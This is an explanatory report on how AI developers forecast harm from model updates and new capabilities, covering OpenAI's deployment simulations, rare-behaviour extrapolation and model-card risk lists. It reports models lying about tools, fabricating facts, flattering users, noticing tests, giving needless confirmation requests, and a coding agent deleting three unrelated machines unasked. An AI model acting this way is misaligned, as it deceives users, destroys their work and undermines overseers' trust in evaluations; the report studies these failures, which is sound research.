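# How well AI developers foresee harm from model updates and from new capabilities

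## Updates, new capabilities and how a forecast of harm is judged

A harm forecast is a statement an AI developer makes before releasing a system about what harm it may cause and, sometimes, how often. Large developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish many such statements with their releases. Some releases are new versions of a model people already use. Others let the public do something no common AI product allowed before, such as copy a stranger's voice or have a program operate a computer for them. Companies and regulators must decide how to use limited testing time and whether to release a system to everyone at once or to a few people first. Both decisions depend partly on which kind of release developers are worse at forecasting.

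### How a model reaches the public

Most of the systems discussed here are built on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and other data to answer questions, write code and operate other software. The model first learns from general data, a phase called pretraining. For Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 model, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data that other models generated. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for ChatGPT. Staff first train the model on examples of ideal answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, reward signals score them on criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

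OpenAI then put a finished candidate through several checks, at least as of May 2025. Staff ran it on stored test questions. In-house experts talked with it at length, in what the company informally called "vibe checks". Safety tests, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user. For the most capable models and for risky new product surfaces, OpenAI added red teaming, in which testers inside and outside the company attack the system to find its weak points. The last check was an A/B test, in which a small number of real users got the new version and staff looked at their ratings and usage. OpenAI kept monitoring the model after launch, and it could withdraw a version because people use the model through the company's own service. It did so within days in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT flatter its users.

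Developers publish a system card with many launches, reporting their tests, the risks they know of and their safeguards. The card for Claude Opus 5 is more than 190 pages long and covers subjects from chemical weapons and hacking to eating disorders, elections and the model's honesty. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which cover all its models together; the system card explains how one new model changes that overall assessment. A smaller release may get only an addendum, such as Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1. Much of a system card is measurement, and readers have to infer the forecast from it. When Anthropic writes that Opus 5 "performs comparably to Claude Opus 4.8" on user wellbeing and child safety, it is in effect forecasting that harms in those areas will not get worse.

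Harm that somebody notices afterwards can be recorded in an incident database, a public collection of reported cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) took the model from aviation, where an accident means substantial damage or loss of life and an incident means that the risk of an accident rose sharply. McGregor's AI Incident Database groups press and academic reports under numbered incidents. For example, incident 3, the Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes, had 18 reports at the time. In MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, a language model reads the reports and rates each incident for 13 kinds of harm, on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Reporting is voluntary, so the sample leans towards incidents that people notice and choose to submit. Harms that build up across many small events, such as lost jobs,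 hardly appear at all. Both gaps affect any comparison of developers' risk lists with recorded incidents.

A staged release first gives access to a few users, or with limits, and widens it as evidence comes in. The term became prominent in 2019 with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Toby Shevlane's Oxford dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, quotes OpenAI's definition: "the gradual release of a family of models over time". OpenAI released four sizes of GPT-2 over nine months (*The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, 2023). It did so to allow time for risk analysis and to learn from the smaller models before releasing the larger ones, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

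Developers now tend to widen access to a model in stages, rather than release successively larger versions. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes the usual pattern, which starts with a small, selected group using a hosted service that the developer can update or switch off. OpenAI followed this pattern with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got access first, with paying users and outside developers due to follow days later. OpenAI planned to give the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers, then to more people working on defence. Staged access depends on the developer keeping control of the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* notes that Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable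 Diffusion in stages, but the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

### Telling an update from a new capability

Changes in a model's type of output, its permissions or the users it reaches are a better guide to an update than its version name, because a company can call almost anything an upgrade.

An incremental update is a new version of a released model or product that takes the same inputs, gives the same kinds of output and has the same permissions. A new capability class is a release that lets ordinary users do a kind of thing that no widely available AI product let them do before. Claude Opus 5 is close to an incremental update. Anthropic presents it as an upgrade to Opus 4.8 that is better at coding and long tasks and still produces only text. But its safeguards let users at every access level search source code for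 security flaws, a change from the safeguards on a sister model, Claude Fable 5.

Changing a model's permissions can change the harm it does, even if the model itself stays the same. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes a system's capabilities from its affordances, meaning the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, such as internet access. A model that can write a convincing fraudulent e-mail does more damage once it can also send it. Apollo Research therefore recommended auditing any proposal to change a system's affordances. Users also gain affordances when a product gives them a new tool, such as one for editing photographs.

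A system's behaviour can also change without a new model. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) sort changes to released systems into three layers. Retraining changes the model layer. The system layer includes the model's standing instructions, the filters around it and the tools it may use. The surface layer includes differences between a chatbot and the version that programmers pay to access through an API. They argue that most current rules focus on the model layer, though many changes happen in the other two.

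A release can be hard to classify as an update or a new capability when it adds a new ability to an existing product. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) announced an upgrade to an existing model, along with new permission for the model to look at a screen, move the cursor, click and type. All users got the upgraded model, and developers could also try computer use as a public beta.

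Image generation in GPT-4o is harder to classify. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes photorealistic pictures and the ability to transform a user's picture, and addresses the "marginal risks" of adding these to a model already in use. This was not an incremental update, because GPT-4o's output had changed. But the public could already make images with OpenAI's earlier DALL·E 3, and whether realistic editing counts as a new kind of thing is a matter of judgement. Some releases fall between the definitions because they add something that is new for the product but not quite new for the world. The next generation of such a tool can look routine again. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) reports safety measures that mostly carry over from version 2.0, though it also reports sketch-based generation and shared prompts.

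In December 2025 the social network X added a button to its website that let people edit any posted image with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people's images with Grok* (2025) reports that the mobile app had offered the same function since at least April, in a menu that appeared when a user pressed and held an image. Complaints followed, as Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*; Reuters counted 102 attempts in ten minutes to put people in photographs into bikinis. If Roboin is right, the button made the tool easier to come across but left its output and permissions unchanged, so it was an incremental update at most. A definition based only on abilities would give no warning in this case, so it should include the users reached as a third test.

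A laboratory that wants to release a model in stages must point to a capability that is both risky and not yet widely available, which is hard because research mostly moves in small steps. Shevlane calls this the identification problem. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, one researcher joked that a 0.8-point improvement on a standard language test had made the model dangerous.

### Why either kind of release might surprise

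One might expect surprises to come from new capabilities, because developers have no past use to learn from. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes the best current forecasting method, which takes real conversations with an earlier model, has the unreleased model write the next reply, and counts how often the reply goes wrong. This is difficult for a tool with no predecessor, because no such conversations exist. *Democratising AI* (2023) argues that wide release shows developers uses and misuses they could not have tested, or even imagined, on their own.

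The rival expectation is that updates surprise developers because nobody examines them closely. In 2025 OpenAI wrote system cards for "big new launches", and it did not announce the April update to GPT-4o because it expected a fairly subtle change. Anthropic says that for models that do not push the frontier, it may omit costly work such as trials of how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks. Outsiders cannot easily make up for this, because none of the nine providers Abraham and Bucknall examined published enough for them to verify that the model on offer is the one in the safety documents.

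Updates sometimes make models worse. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. Its failure measure rose by 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT, while the change was within noise for several other families. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites earlier work in which an update improved the average result but broke particular cases, which an overall score would hide.

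Both expectations could be true, since developers may lack information about new capabilities and also put too little effort into testing updates. If the problem is a lack of past use, even careful developers should miss harms from new capabilities. If it is neglect, the harms they miss in updates should mostly be ones that a test that was fairly easy to run would have caught. The flattery episode is only one case and doesn't settle much, but it looks like neglect, because OpenAI's own behaviour rules discouraged flattery and no test in its launch process tracked it.

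### Grading the forecast and the preparation

A harm counts as foreseen if the developer stated its kind and rough scale beforehand, misjudged if the developer stated the kind but got the form or scale wrong, and missed if the developer never stated the kind. Suppose the maker of an image editor writes before launch that a few users will try to undress people in photographs and will rarely succeed. If that is roughly what happens, the maker foresaw the harm. If thousands succeed every day, the maker misjudged it. If the maker had written only about copyright, it would have missed the harm.

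Preparation gets its own grade, based on whether safeguards aimed at the harm were working at launch, because a developer can predict a harm and still not prevent it. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o "for a while" before April 2025, but those discussions had not yet led to a launch test. For computer use, Anthropic named spam, misinformation and fraud as threats and built classifiers (automatic filters) to detect when harm was occurring. This earns only part of the grade, because building a filter doesn't show that it works. A single combined grade would give the same mark to a developer who did not foresee a harm and one who foresaw it and launched anyway, even though better forecasting could help only the first.

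Grading also needs protection against hindsight, since almost any harm can look obvious once it has happened. Williams and colleagues freeze their procedure for measuring each kind of misbehaviour, then run it on real use after release. They check whether the list left out an important kind of misbehaviour, whether each known kind became more or less common as predicted, and how close the predicted rate was to the real one. An omission from the list corresponds to a miss, and a wrong direction or rate to a misjudgement. Predicted rates are usually given per 100,000 replies, so a grader can show that one was wrong. When a developer writes only that a feature "may provide a new vector" for fraud, the grader has to guess how much fraud the developer expected.

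### Recall and precision

For a whole list of risks two proportions are useful, both borrowed from the study of search engines.

Recall = harms that occurred and appear on the list ÷ all harms that occurred

Precision = listed harms that occurred ÷ all listed harms

Suppose a developer lists 20 risks before a release. Eight of them occur, and so do two harms not on the list. The list included eight of the ten harms that occurred, so its recall is 80%. Eight of its 20 entries occurred, so its precision is 40%.

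The developer could have raised recall without learning anything. If it had added 40 more entries and two of them happened to name the missing harms, recall would have risen to 100%, but precision would have dropped to 10 in 60, or about 17%. Low precision can therefore reveal a list that is merely long, but it doesn't reveal a vague one. Suppose the developer had instead added the single entry "users may misuse the system in unexpected ways", and the grader had counted it as covering both missing harms. Recall would again have been 100%, and precision would have risen to 9 entries in 21, or about 43%. By the same counting, a list with the one entry "the system may cause harm" would score 100% on both measures, though no engineer could build a safeguard from it. The scores are meaningful only if the grader first decides how specific an entry must be to count as a match. A reasonable standard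 is that somebody could have worked out from the entry which test to run or which safeguard to build.

Low precision does not always mean a forecast was poor. A harm that the developer names and then prevents counts as a false alarm, and so does a rare catastrophe that belongs on the list but has not happened. Recall can also be misleading. A harm counts as named even if the developer badly misjudged its scale, and all harms are weighted equally, so a list that names nine minor harms and omits one death has a recall of 90%.

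## Forecasts checked against real use of updated models

The best evidence on how well a developer can forecast the behavior of an updated model comes from OpenAI. Williams and colleagues predicted how often each new ChatGPT model would misbehave, counted how often it did, and published both sets of numbers. They studied GPT-5 and three successors, all "Thinking" versions that reason before they answer. Each release was an update that did much the same job as the model before it.

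### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI calls the method deployment simulation. Staff draw a random sample of users' messages from recent traffic on the old model and delete everything that came after each message in its conversation. The unreleased model then writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product. An automated audit searches these replies for misbehaviour that nobody has named yet, and staff add anything important to their list.

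For each misbehaviour on the list, staff then freeze a grader, a language model with written instructions for recognising it. The forecast is the share of simulated replies that the grader flags. After release, staff check the forecast by running the same grader on real conversations.

OpenAI's older tests, called Challenging Prompts, also use real conversations, but only ones in which earlier models went wrong. They measure how a model handles hard cases but give little indication of how often it will fail in ordinary use. Many other tests use invented situations, which models can often identify as tests. When the team asked a copy of GPT-5.2 to sort GPT-5.2's own conversations into real use and tests, it labelled 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests, compared with between 98.9% and 100% in each of six groups of conventional tests. A model that behaves better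 when it recognises a test would therefore have few clues that a simulation is one.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 700,000 came from two weeks of GPT-5.4 use. The team tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven cover content that OpenAI disallows, such as hate, help with violent crime, and encouraging a user to depend on the chatbot. The other nine mostly cover dishonest conduct, such as claiming to have finished a task or inventing the results of a tool. The sample excluded business customers, programmers using the API, conversations with file attachments, and anyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

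The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact, so GPT-5.4 was the real test. The team registered forecasts for that model on 6 March 2026, before the launch. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when the public had been using the model for weeks. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The main results use the April forecasts, which the team made before seeing the outcomes but after the release, despite what the study's title suggests.

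### The size of an error

Williams and colleagues mostly measure accuracy by what they call the symmetric multiplicative error:

Error = the larger of (predicted rate ÷ observed rate) and (observed rate ÷ predicted rate)

A perfect forecast scores 1. A forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 replies scores 2 if the real rate is either 20 or 5 per 100,000. Simply subtracting one rate from the other would make forecasts of rare misbehaviour look too good. If the forecast is 1 in 100,000 and the real rate is 5 in 100,000, the difference is only 4 in 100,000, but the misbehaviour is five times as common as expected. The team also adds half a case to each count so that a category with no cases doesn't produce an infinite error.

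The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web-browsing tool to do sums while behaving as though it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the team later observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. This harm counts as misjudged because OpenAI had the behaviour on its list but badly underestimated how often it would occur.

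To find the cause, the team had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after release. The replay did not reproduce the observed rates, and this mismatch explained most of the largest errors. If the simulated setting had matched the real one exactly, the largest error would have been about 2.5. The team suspects the mismatch came from the software it used to generate replies, which differed from ChatGPT's own, and says it has since dealt with the problem. Changes in what users asked mattered less, which is fairly encouraging because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what people will type.

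Calculator hacking is also the best evidence for the audit step. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, when OpenAI was not yet tracking it. The team later simulated that launch and found that the audit would have caught it. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, and the team concluded that none occurred more often than about 3 times in 100,000 replies. That conclusion depends on the audit detecting any behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample. Calculator hacking is weak evidence that it does, because it is a single, fairly common behaviour and the test was done in hindsight.

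### Which way the rates moved

Developers deciding whether to launch an update may only need to know whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues looked at cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In the 13 cases involving disallowed content, the simulation got the direction right 12 times (92%) and Challenging Prompts, the older test, 7 times (54%). The comparison leaves out dishonest conduct because Challenging Prompts has no version for it. Across large changes in all the tracked categories, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

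Thirteen cases is a small sample, and the older test made six mistakes partly because it was not sensitive enough. Three of them concerned extremism, where it found no failures in any of the models and so could not predict a change. When small changes are included, the simulation's lead shrinks to 20 correct predictions against 16, out of 27. In its one mistake on a large change, the simulation predicted that disallowed sexual content would fall by about a third from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, but the rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies.

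Still, the simulation seems better than the older test it was meant to improve on. For GPT-5.4, it also came closer to the real rate in six of nine categories. Its advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.047), but the team doesn't treat that result as confirmation because it had corrected an error in the older test's figures after seeing the outcomes. The original March forecasts, the only ones made wholly before launch, did not beat the older test by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.13).

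### No better than assuming no change

Across 60 pairs of forecasts and outcomes, 20 for each of three releases, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as 1.5. Both figures are good, but it takes little skill to match them, because some misbehaviours are over a hundred times as common as others and the common ones tend to stay common from one version to the next. On the 20 rates listed for GPT-5.4, the correlation with the outcome works out at about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 if GPT-5.2's old rates are used as the forecast. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

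Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that simulation would beat this "no change" forecast, which assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. They found no support for it. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse.

The score measures how improbable the graders' count of cases was under a given forecast. To test whether the difference in average score could be luck, the team took the simulation's lead or deficit in each category and tried every combination of reversals. About 66% of these combinations were at least as favorable to the simulation as the real result (p = 0.657), so the study did not support the hypothesis, which required a figure below 5%.

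The table shows where each forecast did well. Rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, simulated | GPT-5.4, observed | Error of simulation | Error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
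| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The simulation did best at predicting lying about tools. The rate tripled, and the simulation predicted the new level almost exactly. But it wrongly expected fabricated facts to halve, and in the team's scoring that error offset the success almost completely. Calculator hacking accounted for most of the simulation's remaining deficit. Overall, a developer who had skipped the simulation and reused last year's numbers would have done about as well. But because the null result depends so heavily on three categories, it doesn't prove that the two methods are equally good.

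That is possible because successive versions are so alike. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, nine of the 20 rates changed by a factor of less than 1.5, and none changed by a factor of more than about six. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than it did from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also adjusting the product during that time. The change between models was larger than the weekly variation only for the most changeable categories.

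The team points out that simulation did better when the change was large enough to matter. It came closer than a forecast of "no change" in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only three of the other nine. The difference is partly due to a steady bias in the simulation, which hardly matters when the real change is large.

A weakness of this defence is that before a launch, a developer knows only which categories the simulation predicts will change, not which ones will. By the rounded figures, the simulation predicted rates that differed from GPT-5.2's observed rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and it came closer to the actual rate than a forecast of "no change" in only four of them. On this evidence, a predicted jump is worth investigating but is not a reliable sign that the jump will happen.

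The "no change" result means a developer that measures its current model carefully already has a decent forecast for the next one. But a forecast of no change can't identify large changes, which are the ones that call for a decision. Both methods missed the rise in emotional reliance, in which the chatbot encourages harmful dependence or exclusivity. The rate went up about two and a half times, while the simulation had predicted a slight fall.

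### Forecasts published since

In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), OpenAI forecast that 56 of every 100,000 replies from the model (0.056%) would be marked as potential harassment. It called the method experimental and warned of "significant biases". In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), the harassment forecast for the largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 8.6 per 100,000. Most of the drop probably came from changes in how OpenAI measured, because when OpenAI simulated the two models side by side, harassment was not among the categories with a significant difference.

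Those changes also prevented OpenAI from checking its published GPT-5.5 forecasts against what happened. The company wrote in July that its method had changed too much for a fair comparison, and that it would make such checks a priority in future. The study's method depends on keeping the graders fixed so that somebody can check the forecasts later.

In the July card, OpenAI corrected for one known problem, steady bias in its simulations, by comparing a simulation of the new model with one of the old model. The bias affects both and mostly cancels out. OpenAI expected disallowed sexual content to rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and poor responses on mental health to fall by a similar proportion. It also found no calculator hacking in the simulation. That forecast particularly needs checking, because the method's estimate for the same behaviour in March was 21 times too low.

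One forecast in the July card got a rough check. OpenAI simulated GPT-5.6 Sol's work as a coding agent for its own staff, and predicted that the model would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to. Monitoring of the model's real use inside the company showed increases of similar size. In one case, a user authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it deleted the contents of three others without asking. This was an easier test than a true forecast, because some of the conversations replayed in the simulation came from an earlier version of the same model.

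### Public conversations instead of private ones

OpenAI's staff designed the study, ran it on the company's private data and graded it with the company's own models, so outsiders cannot repeat it. They can try something similar with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Participants got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish what they typed.

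Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each reply to 100,000 WildChat conversations. Forecasts based on these replies had an average error of 2.44 against real use, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, compared with 50% for guessing.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), two members of the same team, extended the test to five models and 19 categories. Predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Predictions this imprecise can still separate a common problem from a rare one. GPT-5.1 also did its calculator hacking in the old conversations, at a rate similar to its rate in real use, even though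 nobody in 2023 could have seen that behaviour, so a replay can expose the new model's own faults.

The method did much worse for misbehaviour involving tools and longer tasks. In the six categories closest to such work, errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. The forecasts were based on conversations from 2023, when people mostly chatted with models, often for only a turn or two, so the conversations contain few situations in which a model could lie about a tool. These results show that a forecast can become much less accurate when people start using a model in ways that are rare in the conversations it was based on.

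### New abilities, real harm and rare events

Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method is robust to "step-changes in model affordances". Conversations recorded before a model gained an ability contain no requests to use it. OpenAI also says its past traffic may predict use poorly after a major product change or the release of a new tool. All the evidence for the method's accuracy in public use therefore comes from incremental updates.

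The team did make progress on a related difficulty, replaying tasks in which the model acts on other systems. An unreleased coding agent with access to live systems could do the damage that staff are trying to forecast. So the team had another language model simulate the response to each action, and gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, past responses from real tools, and read-only access to network services. A judge model then tried to tell real continuations from simulated ones. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the simulated one as real 50% of the time. It did so 49.5% of the time when the simulator had these resources, and 11.6% when it didn't. This method can simulate coding agents that a company already uses, but it still needs records of that use.

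Simulating staff use also gives a company some warning before it relies on a model internally. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that safety policies built around testing before public release do not adequately manage AI's risks. A later simulation of staff use, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), covered 54,218 coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

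However, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. Astra still had fewer serious flags when OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model voiced this suspicion. Even so, the method may be losing some of one of its main advantages, which was that models couldn't tell it from real use. OpenAI treats the result as a signal about risk inside the company, not as a direct measure of safety outside it.

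This system forecasts what a model will write, so even an accurate forecast doesn't measure harm. A flagged reply may do no harm if a filter blocks it or the user ignores it, while a single reply may do great harm if somebody acts on it. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.5 left out its other safeguards, so the company expected real rates to be lower. The forecasts also include no estimate of how many people would be hurt. The same graders produce both the forecast and the outcome, so if a grader misses half of all harassment, both numbers will be half of what they should be and the forecast can still look perfect.

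The categories also limit what the method can predict. None of the 20 is specifically for flattery, which led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in April 2025, although the mental health category covers replies that reinforce a user's delusions. Developers depend on the audit to find problems outside the 20 categories.

The method also can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less often than once in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, but it would occur dozens of times in a service with hundreds of millions of conversations. Missing it hardly matters if the failure is a swear word, but even one working recipe for a nerve agent may be too many.

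### Extrapolating to rare behaviour

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast failures that have not yet appeared in any test. A model's replies are partly random, so a request that it refuses 999 times in 1,000 will usually look harmless to a tester who tries it once. The probability that a reply shows the unwanted behaviour, called the request's elicitation probability, is still 0.001. A tester can estimate it by sampling many replies to the request, or in some cases calculate it directly from the model.

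Most of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. A larger set of requests will usually contain a worse one, and Jones and colleagues found that the worst gets worse in a regular way. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

Score = −log(−log p)

If S is the score that only one request in n reaches or exceeds, then for large n the relation is close to a straight line:

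log(1/n) ≈ a × S + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in a small test, then extend the line to a much larger n. This way, a test with 1,000 requests can give an estimate for the worst of 100,000, even if every reply in the test was harmless.

The researchers tested this method on Claude models from 2024, using 100,000 machine-written requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk across 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases. Across a wider range of test sizes, forecasts for the most dangerous request were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. Their average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. A forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence. These forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared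 with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

For most of these tests, the team measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little computation. In a smaller test closer to real misuse, it sampled whole replies and checked them for key information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the most dangerous request would succeed more than half the time. The team also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different standing instructions. The errors were small, but a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in a real task.

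The forecasts depend on the small test containing the same kinds of request as the large deployment. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users' habits change, or when attackers notice what works and adapt. Attackers do adapt, so this assumption is the one most likely to fail for deliberate misuse. Someone must also name the behaviour before the method can be used. A developer could use it to estimate how likely a model is to explain how to make chlorine gas, but only after thinking to check for that.

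These experiments simulated deployment with a larger batch of machine-written requests, at most about a thousand times the size of the test. A real service may handle billions of requests, and the team expects its trend line to hold at that scale but has not checked. OpenAI appears to be the only large developer that has published numerical forecasts of its models' misbehaviour together with the rates it later found among real users, and it has done this in full for one launch, GPT-5.4.

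## Developers' risk lists compared with recorded incidents

OpenAI's forecasts predict only what its own models will write. To learn whether developers in general name the harms that later occur, researchers have compared developers' written lists of risks with public records of AI incidents. This comparison covers thousands of models and, unlike a count of flagged replies, includes harm people do with a model's output outside the chat. It is also much rougher, because nobody wrote the lists or the records for this purpose.

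### What model cards list

Hugging Face is a website where companies, academics and hobbyists share AI models. A developer can attach a model card, a short document on what the model does and where it may fail. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected the 461,181 cards on the site in July 2024 and found sections on subjects such as risk, bias and misuse in 64,116 of them.

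About 85% of these sections had no substantive content, mostly because the developer had left the site's template unfilled. The other 9,668 cards contained 37,401 mentions of risks, with many repeats. Rao and colleagues had GPT-4o extract each risk and sort it into one of seven categories. On a sample of 50 risks, its sorting matched human sorting 84% of the time. They sorted the 869 incidents then in the AI Incident Database in the same way. To represent researchers' views, they used 967 risks that the MIT AI Risk Repository had gathered from 43 academic and industry frameworks.

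| Kind of risk or harm | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44.5% | 17.6% | 27.5% |
| System failures and limitations | 37.3% | 23.3% | 23.9% |
| Misinformation | 10.2% | 5.8% | 12.9% |
| Malicious use | 4.0% | 16.6% | 22.4% |
| Privacy and security | 2.9% | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7.0% | 1.5% |
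| Social, economic and environmental harm | 0.5% | 18.1% | 3.6% |

Developers wrote mostly about faults they could find by testing the model themselves, such as biased output or trouble with long texts. Malicious use made up 4% of developers' risk mentions but over 22% of recorded incidents. Most of that gap came from fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, which made up 2.4% of mentions and 14.7% of incidents.

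Researchers came much closer on malicious use overall, at about 17% of their risks, but the types they listed differed from those in the recorded incidents. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm made up about 5% of their risks and less than 1% of incidents, while fraud made up only 4.6% of their risks. Rao and colleagues suggest that both groups overlook misuse because it depends on unpredictable human behaviour. That seems a weak explanation for fraud, because fraudsters have already used the post, the telephone and e-mail, and developers could easily expect them to use a tool that makes convincing fake videos.

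When developers did mention misuse, they were often vague. One card for a text-to-video model listed the risk as "outputs realistic faces". Rao and colleagues point out that realistic faces could lead to many different harms, and that this description doesn't help prevent any of them. It would also be too vague to count towards recall.

Developers wrote more about misuse when their models handled more than text. Models with multimodal input, which accept several kinds of data such as text and pictures, accounted for 14% of all mentions of malicious use and 13% of those about privacy and security. Models with any kind of non-text input accounted for only 9% of all risks. Between October 2022 and July 2024, malicious use also grew fourfold as a share of the risks developers listed, but only to 4%. Rao and colleagues think the spread of multimodal models is the likely reason for this growth.

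The mix of models also makes the overall gap harder to interpret. Language models make up 62% of the models on Hugging Face, while systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository. A developer whose model sorts film reviews has no particular reason to warn about cloned voices. So even if every developer had listed its own model's risks perfectly, some of the gap between 4% and 22% would probably remain.

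### Why a share of mentions is not recall

Suppose 100 developers each list 25 risks, one of which is fraud. Fraud then makes up 4% of mentions. If half of later incidents are frauds, comparing the two percentages will make developers appear to have largely failed to foresee it, even though every developer listed it and recall for fraud is 100%.

Measuring recall would require checking, for each incident, whether the card for the model involved listed the harm. Rao and colleagues compared only the totals for each category. Their result shows which risks developers write about most, and a developer may have far more to write about bias than about fraud because bias takes many forms and affects many groups.

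Copying also inflates the risk totals, because the comparison counts a risk again each time it is copied but counts an incident only once, however many newspapers covered it. Of the 64,116 risk sections, 96% were exact duplicates, perhaps because many developers adapt an existing model and keep its card.

Most of these authors are also not the developers whose forecasts matter most here, since few people who upload a model to Hugging Face run a service with millions of users. The catalogue omits anything published elsewhere, including the long system cards on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own sites. A low share for fraud on Hugging Face is therefore little evidence of what OpenAI expected before a launch.

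The study's firmest finding may be that most risk sections contained no risks. That finding doesn't depend on how risks are categorized, although some developers may have written their warnings elsewhere. Developers can still use the fraud figures when writing these sections. For an image or voice generator, they should probably start with impersonation and scams, and give more detail than "realistic faces".

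### Misuse and "unanticipated" use

In a Carnegie Mellon University study, *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) examined 499 incidents involving generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or video. The incidents came from the AI Incident Database and a similar public collection, AIAAIC. For each incident, two of the researchers read the reports and recorded who was harmed, up to two harms, and every failure that contributed. They worked separately after a training round, then settled their disagreements by discussion.

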